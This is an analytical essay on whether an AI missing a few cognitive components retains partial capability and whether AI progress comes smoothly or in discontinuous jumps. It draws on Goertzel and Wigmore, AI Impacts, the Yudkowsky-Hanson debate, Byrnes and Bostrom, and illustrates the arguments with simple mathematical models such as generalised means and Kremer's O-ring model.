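# Would a mind with most of the parts of human cognition be partly intelligent, and does AI capability advance smoothly or in jumps?

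## The two questions and how they are connected

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do the full range of mental work that people do. Researchers have proposed many tests for recognising a finished AGI, but have found it much harder to say whether a system is a quarter or half of the way there. Goertzel and Wigmore (2011), in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, used an example to suggest a reason. Suppose human-level intelligence requires ten critical components. A system with all ten has human-level intelligence, one with eight works very badly, and one with only six or seven can hardly do anything.

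Goertzel and Wigmore, who were building an AGI system called OpenCog, meant the numbers loosely. They say no theorist has really listed ten sharply separate subsystems. There may be several routes to human-level intelligence, and perhaps one of them needs only seven components, so a system with five of those seven would be crippled. Their underlying idea, the cognitive synergy hypothesis, is that human-level intelligence depends on several components working together, so losing a few reduces intelligence far more than proportionally.

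A component here is any distinguishable ability or mechanism that a mind uses, such as long-term memory, planning or language. A system has partial functionality if it does useful work while lacking one or more components.

The illustration raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The component question is how a system's capability depends on which components it has. The progress question is how capability changes over time as people build better systems. Someone who accepts the ten-component picture may well move from the first to the second, reasoning that if eight components give so little and ten give so much, developers could work for years on weak systems, add the last component, and have a human-level mind. This is the missing-gear argument, on which one small final component could turn a weak system into a very capable one. It needs a further premise about how the components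 arrive, and two toy cases show why.

### Two cases where the answers come apart

If a system has ten components, each with a quality between 0 and 1, and its capability is the product of those qualities, then every component is indispensable, because setting any one to 0 makes the product 0. If engineers raise all ten qualities from 0.5 to 1 at a steady 0.05 a year, capability starts at about 0.001 and reaches 0.03 after four years, 0.11 after six, 0.35 after eight and 1 after ten. The curve is steep, with 40 percent of the total gain coming in the final year, but it has no sudden jump, since the yearly growth factor falls gradually from 2.6 to 1.7. In this example, gradual improvement in each component makes capability rise smoothly, even though the system needs all of them.

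For the opposite case, suppose capability is the average of the ten qualities. If all ten are equally good, a system that lacks one keeps nine tenths of its capability, so partial functionality is excellent. Now suppose every quality has been rising by 0.02 a year and has reached 0.4 when a better training method raises all ten to 0.8 within a year. Capability doubles in that year, so it jumps even though no missing quality was added.

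The two questions are connected only through the way components improve. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that when many people work on a valuable technology, they divide it into subproblems. Some subproblems are complements, meaning that the whole needs all of them. Solving one leaves the others as bottlenecks (weak components that limit what the whole system can do), so a breakthrough on one adds only a little to total progress. Other subproblems are substitutes, meaning that strength in one can make up for weakness in another (the degree to which it can is called compensability). With substitutes, total progress is the sum of many contributions that do not all surge at once, so the surges partly average out. On this argument, progress is fairly smooth under either answer to the component question.

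The half about complements holds only while several bottlenecks remain. If nine of the ten components in the multiplying system are already at 1 and the tenth is at 0.1, capability is 0.1, and a discovery that raises the tenth to 1 multiplies capability by ten at once. So strong interdependence makes a jump possible, but such a jump also requires one component to lag far behind the rest and then improve suddenly. Someone who doubts the missing-gear argument can reject either half.

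### What counts as a jump

Whether progress has jumped depends on what there was reason to expect. AI Impacts is a research group that studies past technologies for evidence about AI. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above the level expected from extrapolating its past trend. The size of a discontinuity is the number of years the same improvement would have taken at the past rate.

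AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a measure that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, and since five years have passed, the discontinuity is 95 years. By the same calculation, the better training method in the averaging case delivered twenty years of progress in one year, a discontinuity of nineteen years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it is at least ten years and large if it is at least a hundred.

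Its example from AI is computer chess. The Swedish Chess Computer Association plays chess programs against one another and rates them on the Elo scale, a points system for playing strength. AI Impacts found a discontinuity in these ratings in 2007, worth a bit over five years of previous progress. Its later case study, *Historic trends in chess AI*, dates the jump to 2008 and puts it at four years, the only notable break in very regular progress between 1984 and 2018. Subtracting the year that had passed may account for most of the difference between the two estimates. Even this small jump was partly an artefact of testing, because the association moved some programs onto a much faster computer at the same time as a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. Other rating lists that had kept the same hardware also showed a large jump, so better software caused some of it.

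Applying the definition requires judgment about which stretch of the past counts as the trend and whether it was linear or exponential. AI Impacts also sets aside cases where a measure rises above zero for the first time. For example, the number of Xootr brand scooters went from zero to one on the first day of production, which was unimportant even though it amounted to infinitely many years of progress at the previous rate. The first AGI will likewise take the number of AGIs from zero to one. AI Impacts thinks that if such an arrival matters, some broader measure that people were already improving, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, should jump as well.

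### Why the choice of measure matters

Progress in any technology can be measured in several ways. For the cotton gin, a machine that takes the seeds out of cotton, AI Impacts lists the amount ginned per minute in perfect laboratory conditions, the amount ginned per worker per day, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of ginned cotton and the number of injuries to workers, among others. A new gin could produce a jump on some of these measures and improve little on the rest. For AI, the main options are technical scores, usefulness and economic effect.

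Steady technical progress can bring a sudden gain in usefulness. Boats may improve a little every year and still become far more valuable in the year they can first reach the next island. AI Impacts thinks it is more likely that technical performance will jump while value for money changes little. Suppose a gun is a hundred times more useful if its bullets travel just over 500 metres per second than if they travel just under, and existing guns manage 100. Manufacturers will then spend heavily to reach 500, up to the point where the new gun costs nearly a hundred times as much to make, so value for money will hardly change. AI Impacts presents this as a theoretical argument and does not know how well the evidence supports it. The argument also seems to depend on manufacturers knowing where the threshold is. Developers who do not know which component their system lacks, or how much it would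 add, have no such target.

Economic effects can lag far behind capability, so a sudden jump in capability could still change the economy gradually. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) treat capability, deployment and the transformation of society as separate stages. They cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median forecast for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Question wording alone can shift such estimates by ten to fifteen years, so it may explain some of this 69-year gap, but it can't explain all of it.

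Whether progress looks smooth also depends on how broad the measure is. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), specific abilities can appear unpredictably even while overall performance improves steadily. The report's example is that AI models improved sharply at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step. A claim that "AI jumped" or "AI progressed smoothly" therefore means little without a stated measure.

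### Fast progress, sudden emergence and what comes after

Progress can be extremely fast without any discontinuity. If a capability doubles in eight years, then in four, then in two, with each doubling taking half as long as the last, all the doublings fit within sixteen years. Growth eventually becomes as fast as one likes (though in reality some limit would intervene), yet the curve has no break. An observer who took the first doubling as the trend would count the second as eight years of progress in four, and report a four-year discontinuity. AI Impacts assumes a straight line or an exponential unless the data very clearly follow some other curve, so its method can find jumps in a history that was merely accelerating.

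People who disagree about whether AI capability will jump are sometimes measuring it against different things. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities rise fairly smoothly with computing power, research effort and data. The assumption does not cover progress over calendar time. If AI systems took over much of AI research, the amount of research done in a year could rise sharply, and capability might then jump within a year while still rising smoothly relative to research effort.

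They may also have different moments in mind. Garfinkel (2020), in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, separated two hypotheses that writers often discuss as one. Sudden emergence is a jump from mostly inconsequential AI systems to extremely capable ones. An explosive aftermath is a burst of further improvement once AGI exists, which most accounts attribute to AI systems improving AI. The wiki entry *Sudden emergence* describes sudden emergence as a discontinuity to AGI rather than from it. It also notes that people who speak of a "hard takeoff" often don't make clear which of the two they mean.

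AGI might arrive abruptly and then improve at an ordinary pace, perhaps because computing power holds it back, or it might arrive gradually and then accelerate. Garfinkel described a gradual arrival in a podcast interview with Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. In his description, AI systems take over more human tasks each year, while individual systems grow more general and more independent. By the time one system can do everything a person can, it may already far outperform people at most tasks, and many other highly capable systems may exist. This doesn't rule out very rapid improvement afterwards. Even then, as AI Impacts points out, a feedback loop in which each step makes the next a little faster is not strictly a discontinuity, though it could look much like one from the outside.

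The missing-gear argument is an argument for sudden emergence. Evidence about whether minds work with parts missing is relevant to that hypothesis. It is much less relevant to what happens afterward, which depends on how strongly AI progress feeds back into AI research.

Whether AI capability advances smoothly or in jumps affects how much warning people will get and whether they can test safety methods on systems too weak to do great harm. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on a debate between two AI safety researchers, says that gradual progress would leave time to study AIs slightly below human level and to bring governments on board, while a sudden takeoff would give little warning. Google DeepMind's safety plan relies on gradual progress. Its researchers aim to handle the capability gains they can foresee and to find mistakes in the plan by testing as models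 improve, so the plan doesn't have to be safe for arbitrarily powerful systems from the start. It can tolerate some surprises if they are rare, stay within a narrow ability, and don't take a model from complete incapacity to reliable performance in a single step. If adding one missing part completed a whole mind, the last two conditions would fail. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that human and institutional responses may not speed up along with AI, so even smooth progress could be too fast for people to respond in time.

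## Arguments from the architecture of minds

Goertzel and Wigmore introduced their ten components to explain why researchers can't agree on a test of partial progress toward AGI. In one test, a robot has to enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee, which means finding the machine, working out its buttons and locating the coffee. In others, a program has to answer questions about a story, or learn a new video game from experience alone. For each test, some researchers believe that only a system well on the way to AGI could pass, while others expect someone to pass it with narrow AI, meaning a program written for that one task. Settling the disagreement would take many people working hard for a long time.

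### Why a half-built general mind might lose to a simple program

In their explanation, a property of a complex system as a whole is "tricky" if it depends sensitively on the details of how the system is built, so that a seemingly small change in the parts can transform the behaviour of the whole. They suppose that general intelligence is tricky for any system with limited computing resources, partly because of cognitive synergy.

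Synergy alone doesn't explain why the tests fail. A system with six of the ten components might be feeble and still beat everything else available, and a test would then register progress. So Goertzel and Wigmore add a stronger hypothesis, tricky cognitive synergy. They suppose that for any given task, a program much simpler than any six of the components can do the task much better than those six. This could be true if a component that has to cooperate with nine others is harder to build, or has to be more complicated, than one that works alone. Both possibilities matched their experience with OpenCog, where fitting a process into the whole usually took more work than preparing a similar process for use by itself. If the hypothesis holds, a specialised program will pass any test before a half-finished general system does, so passing doesn't indicate progress toward AGI.

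This inference has a gap, because the extra effort of building a general system explains why a specialised program is easier to build, but not why it should perform better. Losing to a specialised program also doesn't stop a general system from improving. Suppose a six-component system scores 10 on some test, an eight-component system scores 25 and a specialised program scores 60. The specialised program wins both times, but the general system has improved. However, outsiders who see a score of 25 can't tell whether it came from a maturing general system or from a shortcut. In the discussion below the essay, Goertzel accepted roughly this. He wrote that researchers can measure progress within one approach, provided they trust the approach. They lack a measure based only on accomplishments that requires no opinion about the system's insides.

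The argument also depends heavily on the phrase "any given task". Even if a good specialised program exists for every task, a collection of such programs may not cover tasks its builders didn't foresee. Goertzel agreed that a wide range of unannounced tasks might defeat even a "grab-bag" of narrow programs. He predicted that on a test like this most AGI programs would do very poorly until they reached a critical level of internal completeness, then make a large jump, which he called the "AGI Sputnik Moment", and then improve steadily. This prediction depends on ordinary synergy and a final component that arrives late, not on competition from narrow programs. Today's AI systems are a natural test of it because they are useful for a great many tasks despite obvious gaps.

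### When missing results are not evidence

Goertzel and Wigmore concluded that AGI developers shouldn't worry much about producing compelling intermediate results. Two thirds of an AGI system may be of little use, just as two thirds of a human brain may be, so a project without impressive results may still be on the right path.

If, for illustration, 80 percent of sound AGI projects and 20 percent of unsound ones had something impressive to show halfway through, then having nothing to show should cut the odds that a project is sound by a factor of four. If tricky synergy is true, perhaps only 20 percent of sound projects would impress anyone at that stage either, and a lack of results would leave the odds unchanged. This would keep sound projects from being unfairly rejected, but it would shield unsound ones just as well. The odds that an untried design for a mind is sound were presumably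 low to begin with, and only theory could then raise them. Developers would also lose their usual way of discovering mistakes.

The conclusion depends on the hypothesis, which the essay supports with qualitative arguments but doesn't claim to prove. On the same numbers, someone who thinks tricky synergy is as likely to be true as false should still cut the odds of soundness by a little over a third. Goertzel and Wigmore said they would love to have a rigorous test, and there's no reason to doubt them, but their argument would also serve as an excuse for a project that was never going to work.

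Richard Loosemore, another AGI researcher, replied that the problem exists within the components as well as between them. He pictured a space of designs, in which each point *x* is a complete choice of mechanisms, and a space of behaviours, in which *B(x)* is the behaviour that *x* produces. Developers whose system works poorly want a slightly better behaviour *B(y)*, and they hope that *y* is close to *x*. Loosemore expected many regions where *y* is very far from *x*. A team tuning its system in one of these regions would stop making progress without knowing why.

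Loosemore took this to be the same point as Goertzel and Wigmore's, but it seems to have a different consequence. Progress can jump or collapse if a small change in mechanism causes a large change in behaviour, and it stalls if a small gain in behaviour requires an enormous change in mechanism. Both can happen in the same mapping from mechanism to behaviour, so the argument from complexity gives some reason to expect uneven progress in general, but much less reason to expect one large jump when the last component is added.

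Loosemore proposed staying as close as possible to the design of the human brain. Evolution works by trial and error, so he thought it must have found a region somewhere near that design where the mapping is relatively smooth. Goertzel was more hopeful that careful analysis could find a workable design elsewhere. If Loosemore was right about evolution, then in at least one region slightly worse designs produce minds that work only slightly less well, and the ten-component picture is too steep there.

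### The missing gear

The same fact about evolution limits the missing-gear argument. Its best-known version comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who has long argued that AI could become vastly more capable in a very short time. In a 2008 blog debate, mainly with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky pointed to the large gap in ability between humans and chimpanzees, despite their close relation. He thought the gap hinted at a threshold in general intelligence, as with a machine that becomes "far more powerful once the last gear is added".

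He called this only a light suggestion, because the two lineages had been separate long enough for much complex adaptation, and the difference could have come from a long cascade of changes. He also said the comparison might not apply at all to AI systems, which programmers build by other means.

Yudkowsky's most important caveat is that evolution can't literally leave out a gear and add it last, as a clockmaker could, because natural selection keeps a part only if it already does some good. So the minds of human ancestors must have worked at every stage, and the last changes must have turned a working mind into a much better one. In a passage quoted in the wiki entry *Missing gear for intelligence*, he said that anyone who believes in such a leap has to say what those changes were, and he offered two candidates. One was reflection, the brain's ability to model or control itself. The other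 was motivation, since more curious individuals might have used the brainpower they already had in different directions. If the change was in motivation, he would not expect AI development to show the same leap. AI would instead be effective at an earlier stage than human evolution suggests, presumably because developers can point a system at useful problems from the start.

Engineers, unlike evolution, can leave a gear out. A team that followed Goertzel and Wigmore's advice to press on without intermediate results would be building a machine with gaps it meant to fill later. A literal missing gear is therefore more plausible in an engineered mind than in the history of the human brain. But the team would have to be willing to spend years on something that barely works, and the more money there is in AI, the more likely a rival is to sell something that works a little.

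### A small part or a large insight

People use the image of a last gear for two different ideas. *Missing gear for intelligence* uses "missing gear" only for a small final piece. Its companion entry, *Secret sauce for intelligence*, covers the view that the final piece is a big conceptual breakthrough.

Yudkowsky's own writing supports both. He has remarked that removing a few simple gears that make up 2 percent of a machine's mass can reduce its performance by far more than 2 percent. His example was feral children, who grow up without the mental habits that other people would have taught them. He has also argued that a seven-day lead over the nearest competitor could become decisive, which suggests that the leader need not be a great breakthrough ahead. Yet elsewhere he says that intelligence is mostly architecture and that architecture is mostly deep insights.

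It matters which he means, because that affects when developers would add the part. A small part is easy to add, so developers who know what it is will add it early rather than last. Yudkowsky made a similar point about the skills that feral children lack, which he didn't expect to take long to redevelop. To cause a jump, a small part has to be easy to build but hard to recognise. This is possible, since people put wheels on suitcases surprisingly late, but it is a more specific claim than the image of a gear suggests.

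Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written widely about AI risk, offered some evidence that small changes are enough to make a mind far more able. The mathematician John von Neumann was far more able than a typical professor, though their brains must have had nearly the same architecture, and von Neumann's can't have contained separate improvements to many different modules. So perhaps a few design tweaks would improve an AI as much, and a small, lucky project might find them first. The argument assumes that the difference came from few changes, but many slight inherited advantages could also have added up to it. The comparison suggests that human-level systems could improve a great deal through small adjustments, which is relevant to what happens after AGI, but it tells us little about a mind with a part missing because both minds were complete.

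AI can also become useful suddenly without anyone having found a missing part. *Missing gear for intelligence* imagines an AI with an IQ of 30 that is no help in AI research and one with an IQ of 35 that can automate some piece of it, though every ability has improved only a little. Or several teams may have equally good systems until one team realises that its system can speed up a particular kind of research. A sudden jump in usefulness therefore does not by itself show that somebody has just found the last component.

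A large insight needn't produce a jump either. Researchers might find it early, when computers are too expensive to exploit it, and capability would then rise with the hardware. They might already have found it, or they might need years of tinkering to get it working well. In his book on superintelligence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a case where an insight does produce a jump. Programmers lack one key insight for a long time while everything else is ready, so when they find it, AI leaps from below human level to far above it. In *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's notes and discussion on the book, a commenter objects that such things seem to happen rarely on a large scale, and that someone could tell the same story about any project. The objection is fair, because the story is a forecast only if there is some reason to think that intelligence, in particular, depends on a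 large insight that nobody has had yet.

### One core or many modules

Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about this. *Secret sauce for intelligence* explains one version of their dispute by comparing cars with cities. A car is a single technology that a company can specialise in making, whereas a city is a collection of separate technologies under one name, which no company could specialise in. People who expect a breakthrough think of intelligence as more like a car.

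In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that large language models (AI systems trained mainly to predict human text) don't have. His evidence is the human cortex, which he describes as more or less a single learning algorithm, repeated across about a hundred million similar units and starting from random settings. The instructions for the whole brain have to fit into the genome, along with those for the rest of the body. Yet people with this same brain design invented farming, science and rockets, none of which has much to do with life on the African savannah. An ordinary person can also learn to pilot a new kind of remote-controlled robot within hours. Byrnes expects a future AI with the right algorithm to learn new jobs in the same way, so much of the engineering now needed to fit AI to each job would become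 unnecessary.

The cortex shows that a learning algorithm with these powers exists, but it shows less about how simple the algorithm is. *Secret sauce for intelligence* puts the information in the human genome at about 750 megabytes, and the share that builds the brain must be much smaller. But even a few tens of megabytes could hold a lot of specialised machinery, so the limit rules out only a very elaborate inborn design. Byrnes also notes that neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers of the cortex do. Nobody knows how the algorithm works, so it's hard to be confident that it's simple.

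Byrnes guesses that once the new kind of AI first seems relevant, it will take between zero and thirty person-years of research to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people in essentially every field. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence, implies millions of person-years for the same progress. Byrnes expects the transition to take at most two calendar years, and wouldn't rule out it happening within a single training run. His estimates don't depend on AI systems improving themselves, a step he says Yudkowsky emphasized too much.

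He explains these numbers by contrasting brain-like AI with language models, which acquire human skills quickly by imitating human text. An AI that works like a brain would have to build up its own understanding, so it would be unimpressive for a long time, especially next to language models. But he thinks any obstacle that could keep it from superintelligence would already have kept it from doing useful intellectual work. He compares it to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that took little more.

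One reply, which Byrnes associates with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, is that developers would use every available advantage before their systems reached human level. They would run a mediocre mind faster, make it bigger or copy it many times to make up for its weaknesses, so those advantages wouldn't all be added at the end. Byrnes answers that smooth progress then needs some other bottleneck, and he can't see what it would be. It would have to let the system do impressive things but keep it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work.

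Another reply is that someone would have found such a valuable core by now. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare where there is a lot of money to be made, though he names a few, such as Bitcoin. He also cites the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had stayed open for a long time despite a million-dollar prize. A large reward doesn't guarantee a quick solution, and the answer may still be simple even if the search is long, since many proofs that took a lot of work to discover look elegant afterwards.

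### Hanson's alternative

Hanson's candidate for the bottleneck was computing resources and a vast amount of mental content, meaning particular knowledge and skills as opposed to the general architecture that uses them. In *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), a summary of his position after the two men had argued the question again before an audience, he says that future superintelligences will owe their abilities mainly to these, and that architectural innovations will be minor additions.

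His main reason comes from the economics of innovation. In most fields, most of the value comes from many small improvements, and the rare improvements with wide scope usually need many small ones to support them. Intelligence covers nearly every mental task, so it has about the widest scope there is. He also cites veterans of the field who say that proposals for new AI architectures mostly rearrange older ideas. He adds that many AI successes came when computers became cheap enough to run old methods on a larger scale.

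Hanson also used one of Yudkowsky's own examples against him. Eurisko, a program from the 1980s, could modify its own methods, and Yudkowsky admired it more than any other AI system. Its creator, Douglas Lenat, concluded that the main obstacle was a lack of content, because the more one knows, the faster one can learn. Lenat went on to build CYC, an enormous collection of common-sense facts that people entered by hand. Hanson admitted that CYC still didn't learn fast, but suggested that it might need more content or a different kind of content.

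*Debating Yudkowsky* also lists Yudkowsky's evidence for undiscovered architectural insights, some of which concerns chimpanzees. The rest Hanson thought he could explain without any such insight:

- People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, which might suggest a common core. Hanson replied that the correlation could come from abilities that support one another, from able people marrying one another, or from some chemical resource that the whole brain uses.
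- People make systematic errors in reasoning, which might suggest that a better design is possible. Hanson replied that any mind has to trade accuracy against speed and cost, and that the errors may do little harm in real choices.
- The invention of science sped up progress in many fields at once. Hanson replied that it required enough people in communication with one another, and no change in the brain.

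These replies show that the evidence is compatible with Hanson's picture but not that it favours his picture, and he mostly doesn't claim that it does.

Both sides have since turned out to be somewhat wrong. In 2008 Hanson expected AI systems that could use CYC well before any that could use ordinary human writing. Language models learned from ordinary writing without needing CYC. But they became capable by absorbing an immense amount of content, helped by much cheaper computing, which is close to what he said would matter. Yudkowsky wrote in 2021 that AI had become general faster and earlier than the view he had defended against Hanson suggested.

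The disagreement is largely about how many insights it would take to create a very capable general AI. In a passage quoted in *Secret sauce for intelligence*, Hanson agrees that a small team could pull far ahead if one or two unanticipated insights were enough. He doubts that so few would be, and says elsewhere that neither view is easy to prove wrong. To make progress on the question, he has proposed collecting data on software projects to see whether gains in some branch of AI come in larger lumps than gains in other software.

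### What a missing part would cost

If intelligence has a core, the effect of a missing part depends on which part it is. A system without the core can still have many skills that people have programmed or trained into it, but it will fail wherever it has to work out something new. If the system has the core but lacks something else, the loss may be small and temporary, because the system can learn or build a substitute. On Byrnes's account, a mind with no special ability to control robots soon acquires one. Goertzel and Wigmore, by contrast, hold that the loss of any few components is ruinous.

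Hanson's view suggests that a mind loses less when a part is missing. A mind that lacks one body of knowledge does badly at the tasks that use it and is somewhat worse at learning related things. Adding that knowledge improves performance on those tasks but doesn't affect most others, so no single addition transforms the whole mind.

However, a mind made of modules won't necessarily degrade gently. It would if each module handled one kind of task from beginning to end, but a more plausible kind of module does a narrow piece of work that many tasks need. Suppose a mind has twenty modules and tasks use them equally often. If each task needs five modules, losing one module spoils a quarter of all tasks. If each task needs fifteen, it spoils three quarters. To predict how a mind degrades, we therefore need to know not only that it has many parts, but also how many of them a typical task uses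 and whether the others can stand in for a missing one.

The two pictures may also describe different stages of the same mind. A general learning process could start with little built in and grow specialised modules through experience. Damage to an adult mind would then remove particular abilities, while a flaw in the learning process would prevent most abilities from developing. Finding that adults with brain injuries keep most of their abilities would therefore not show what would happen to a mind that never had the right learning process.

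### A general reasoner that adds nothing at first

Bostrom describes a system in which an important part works and improves without any visible result. In his model, a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by its recalcitrance, meaning its resistance to improvement. He then imagines an AI with two subsystems, one that uses specialised techniques for particular kinds of problem and one that reasons in a general way. The AI uses whichever solution is better. While the general subsystem is weaker, it contributes nothing, however fast it improves. Once it overtakes the specialised one, the whole AI begins to improve at the general subsystem's pace, without any increase in effort.

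For example, suppose the specialised subsystem starts at 50 points and gains 1 a year, while the general one starts at 10 and gains 10 a year. Over the first four years, the AI's performance rises from 50 to 54. The general subsystem takes over about halfway through the fifth year. Performance reaches 60 after five years, which is five years ahead of the old trend, and 70 after six, which is fourteen years ahead. The rate of improvement changes abruptly when the general subsystem takes over, but there is no jump in the performance of either subsystem or of the AI as a whole.

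For this reason, a comment in *Superintelligence 6* argues that the case doesn't show recalcitrance falling. The general subsystem was easy to improve all along, but observers who looked only at overall performance thought it was hard. Developers who tested the general subsystem by itself would have seen the change coming years ahead. The change would surprise only people who chose a poor measure or had no access to the parts.

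Goertzel and Wigmore's argument about tests is similar, except that the two subsystems belong to rival projects. Specialised programs win every test while the general system is immature, and then the general system overtakes them. Bostrom's version is easier to accept because the general reasoner can improve steadily and doesn't have to be useless until it is complete. It too implies that we should be careful about judging general systems by whether they beat specialised ones. But developers can't use it to excuse a lack of results, since the general part should improve measurably when tested alone.

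Another of Bostrom's examples is closer to a missing gear. An AI finally learns to read as well as a ten-year-old, but at the speed of a computer. Within weeks it could absorb a great library, so a single new ability would give it centuries of stored content. *Superintelligence 6* includes an obvious question: why hadn't the system already read most of the internet while it was learning to read? Language models did learn to handle text by processing huge amounts of it, so they gained the ability and the content together, and no large store of unread text was left at the end. Developers tend to use whatever partly works, which leaves less for the last component to add.

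### A mind that manages its own thinking badly

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, has listed abilities he thinks AI still needs, including understanding language as people do, learning cumulatively, discovering new kinds of action and managing its own mental activity. The last means deciding what to think about, for how long, and when to give up on a line of thought. Suppose an AI system had the first three abilities and good perception, but was mediocre or poor at managing its own thinking.

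On one reading of the dispute, Christiano would expect this system to be reasonably capable, though less so than one with every ability, while Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would expect it to be much less capable. They base this partly on the chimpanzee comparison and partly on ideas about what general intelligence is, which Christiano finds too unclear to be persuasive. The example is about as favorable to Yudkowsky's side as any could be, because reflection was the first candidate he named for the change that made human minds so powerful.

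The weakness probably matters more on longer tasks. Suppose the system chooses a sensible next step 90 percent of the time and can't recover from a bad choice. It will finish a three-step task 73 percent of the time, but a fifty-step task only about 0.5 percent of the time. If it chose well 99 percent of the time, it would finish the fifty-step task about 60 percent of the time. The weaker system would seem capable on short questions, with a minor flaw, but would be close to useless for a month of independent work. A modest improvement in one ability could therefore look like ordinary progress to a tester who set short questions and like a new kind of mind to an employer who wanted the month of work.

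The outcome also depends on what can substitute for the weak ability. A person could plan the work and check each step, or the system could make many attempts and keep the best. Christiano's expectation is reasonable if such substitutes work well enough to be worth paying for, and Yudkowsky's is reasonable if they mostly don't.

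## Mathematical models of how components combine

Goertzel and Wigmore gave no formula for their ten components, and many curves would fit the remark that a system with eight of them works very badly. A few simple rules for combining components make the idea precise, but their predictions differ widely on how much performance drops without a component and how it changes while someone is adding that component.

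### From averages to bottlenecks

One formula covers most of these rules. If a system has *n* components with qualities *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, their generalised mean is

M = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, calls *p* a compensability exponent. At *p* = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, or arithmetic mean. Lowering *p* gives low qualities more influence. As *p* approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* qualities. At *p* = −1, it is the harmonic mean, which is *n* divided by the sum of the reciprocals. As *p* goes toward minus infinity, the result approaches the quality of the weakest component.

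Take ten components, nine of them at 1. The table shows the system's capability as the tenth improves.

| Quality of the tenth component | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (*p* = 1) | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Geometric mean (*p* = 0) | 0 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 1 |
| Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) | 0 | 0.53 | 0.91 | 1 |
| Minimum (*p* → −∞) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1 |

If the tenth component is missing, the system still has some capability when the exponent *p* is above 0, though only 0.35 at *p* = 0.1, and it has none when *p* is 0 or below.

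If the other nine components are at 1, raising the tenth from 0.1 to 1 multiplies capability by 1.1 under the arithmetic mean, 1.26 under the geometric, 1.9 under the harmonic and 10 under the minimum. Raising it from 0 to 1 adds a tenth of full capability under the arithmetic mean, but takes capability from zero to full under the other three. Those three differ in when the gain comes. Under the geometric mean, capability reaches 79 percent of its full level when the component is only at 0.1. Under the minimum it reaches 10 percent at that point, then rises at the same rate as the component. So gradual improvement in the last component may or may not produce a jump, even if every component is indispensable.

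The leap under the geometric mean also depends on the number substituted for zero. Fourati scores abilities from 0 to 100 and replaces any zero with a millionth of a point, so that one failed test doesn't reduce the whole result to 0. With nine components at 100 and one at 0, the geometric mean is then 16, but it would be 32 if the substitute were a thousandth of a point. No test of an ability could measure the difference between those two substitutes, so the geometric mean is a poor guide to systems that entirely lack something. It is more reliable once the weak ability is measurable. Fourati simulates raising one AI model's weak ability to 30, and the same change would bring the mean in this example to 89.

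Fourati's own summary score averages the results for all exponents from −1 to 1. He argues that a system with a severe gap shouldn't be called generally intelligent, however high its average. That may be a reasonable way to use the word "general", but a score based on an exponent chosen for this purpose doesn't measure how much useful work the system can do.

### All together, or one at the end

When all ten components have the same quality *x*, every generalised mean equals *x*. The plain product equals *x*¹⁰, which is why it rises so steeply when all the components improve together. The product is the geometric mean raised to the tenth power, so both rank systems in the same order and fall to 0 when any component does. The steep curve therefore comes from a separate assumption about how much output increases when every component improves by a given amount, not from the components' dependence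 on one another.

Suppose each of ten components takes ten years to rise steadily from 0 to 1, and output is their product. If all ten rise together, output is 0.35 after nine years and 1 after ten, so nearly two thirds of the gain comes in the final year. If nine are already finished and the tenth is only starting, output starts at 0 and grows by 0.1 a year. The missing-gear argument describes the second case, which produces the gentler curve unless the last component develops quickly.

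The product and the minimum differ when more than one component is weak. If the two weakest are at 0.1 and 0.3, raising the weakest to 1 lifts the minimum only to 0.3 but multiplies the product by ten, whatever the state of the other components. Google DeepMind's argument that the remaining bottlenecks limit the effect of any single breakthrough therefore fits the minimum best. Under the product rule, those bottlenecks keep the absolute gain small, but a tenfold increase would still be a large discontinuity relative to an extrapolated exponential trend.

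### The O-ring model

Economists have used the product rule for decades. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named his model after the seals whose failure in the cold destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had thousands of other components. In the model, making a product takes *n* tasks, and a worker's skill *q* is the average share of the product's value that survives when that worker performs a task. Apart from the contribution of equipment, output per worker is proportional to all the *q*'s multiplied together. Kremer assumes that mistakes are independent and that quantity can't replace quality, so two mediocre chefs can't replace one good one.

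Small differences in skill then lead to large differences in output. Ten workers with a skill of 0.99 preserve 90 percent of the product's value, while ten with a skill of 0.95 preserve 60 percent. A skilled worker is also worth more to a firm whose other workers are skilled, so each firm ends up with workers of similar skill.

In Kremer's model, low skill at a few tasks creates a bottleneck. If everyone's skill at two of the tasks halves, output falls by 75 percent, and so does the benefit of improving skill at any other task. Skill at those two tasks becomes very valuable. AI developers who could identify their system's weakest component would have the same incentive to work on it first.

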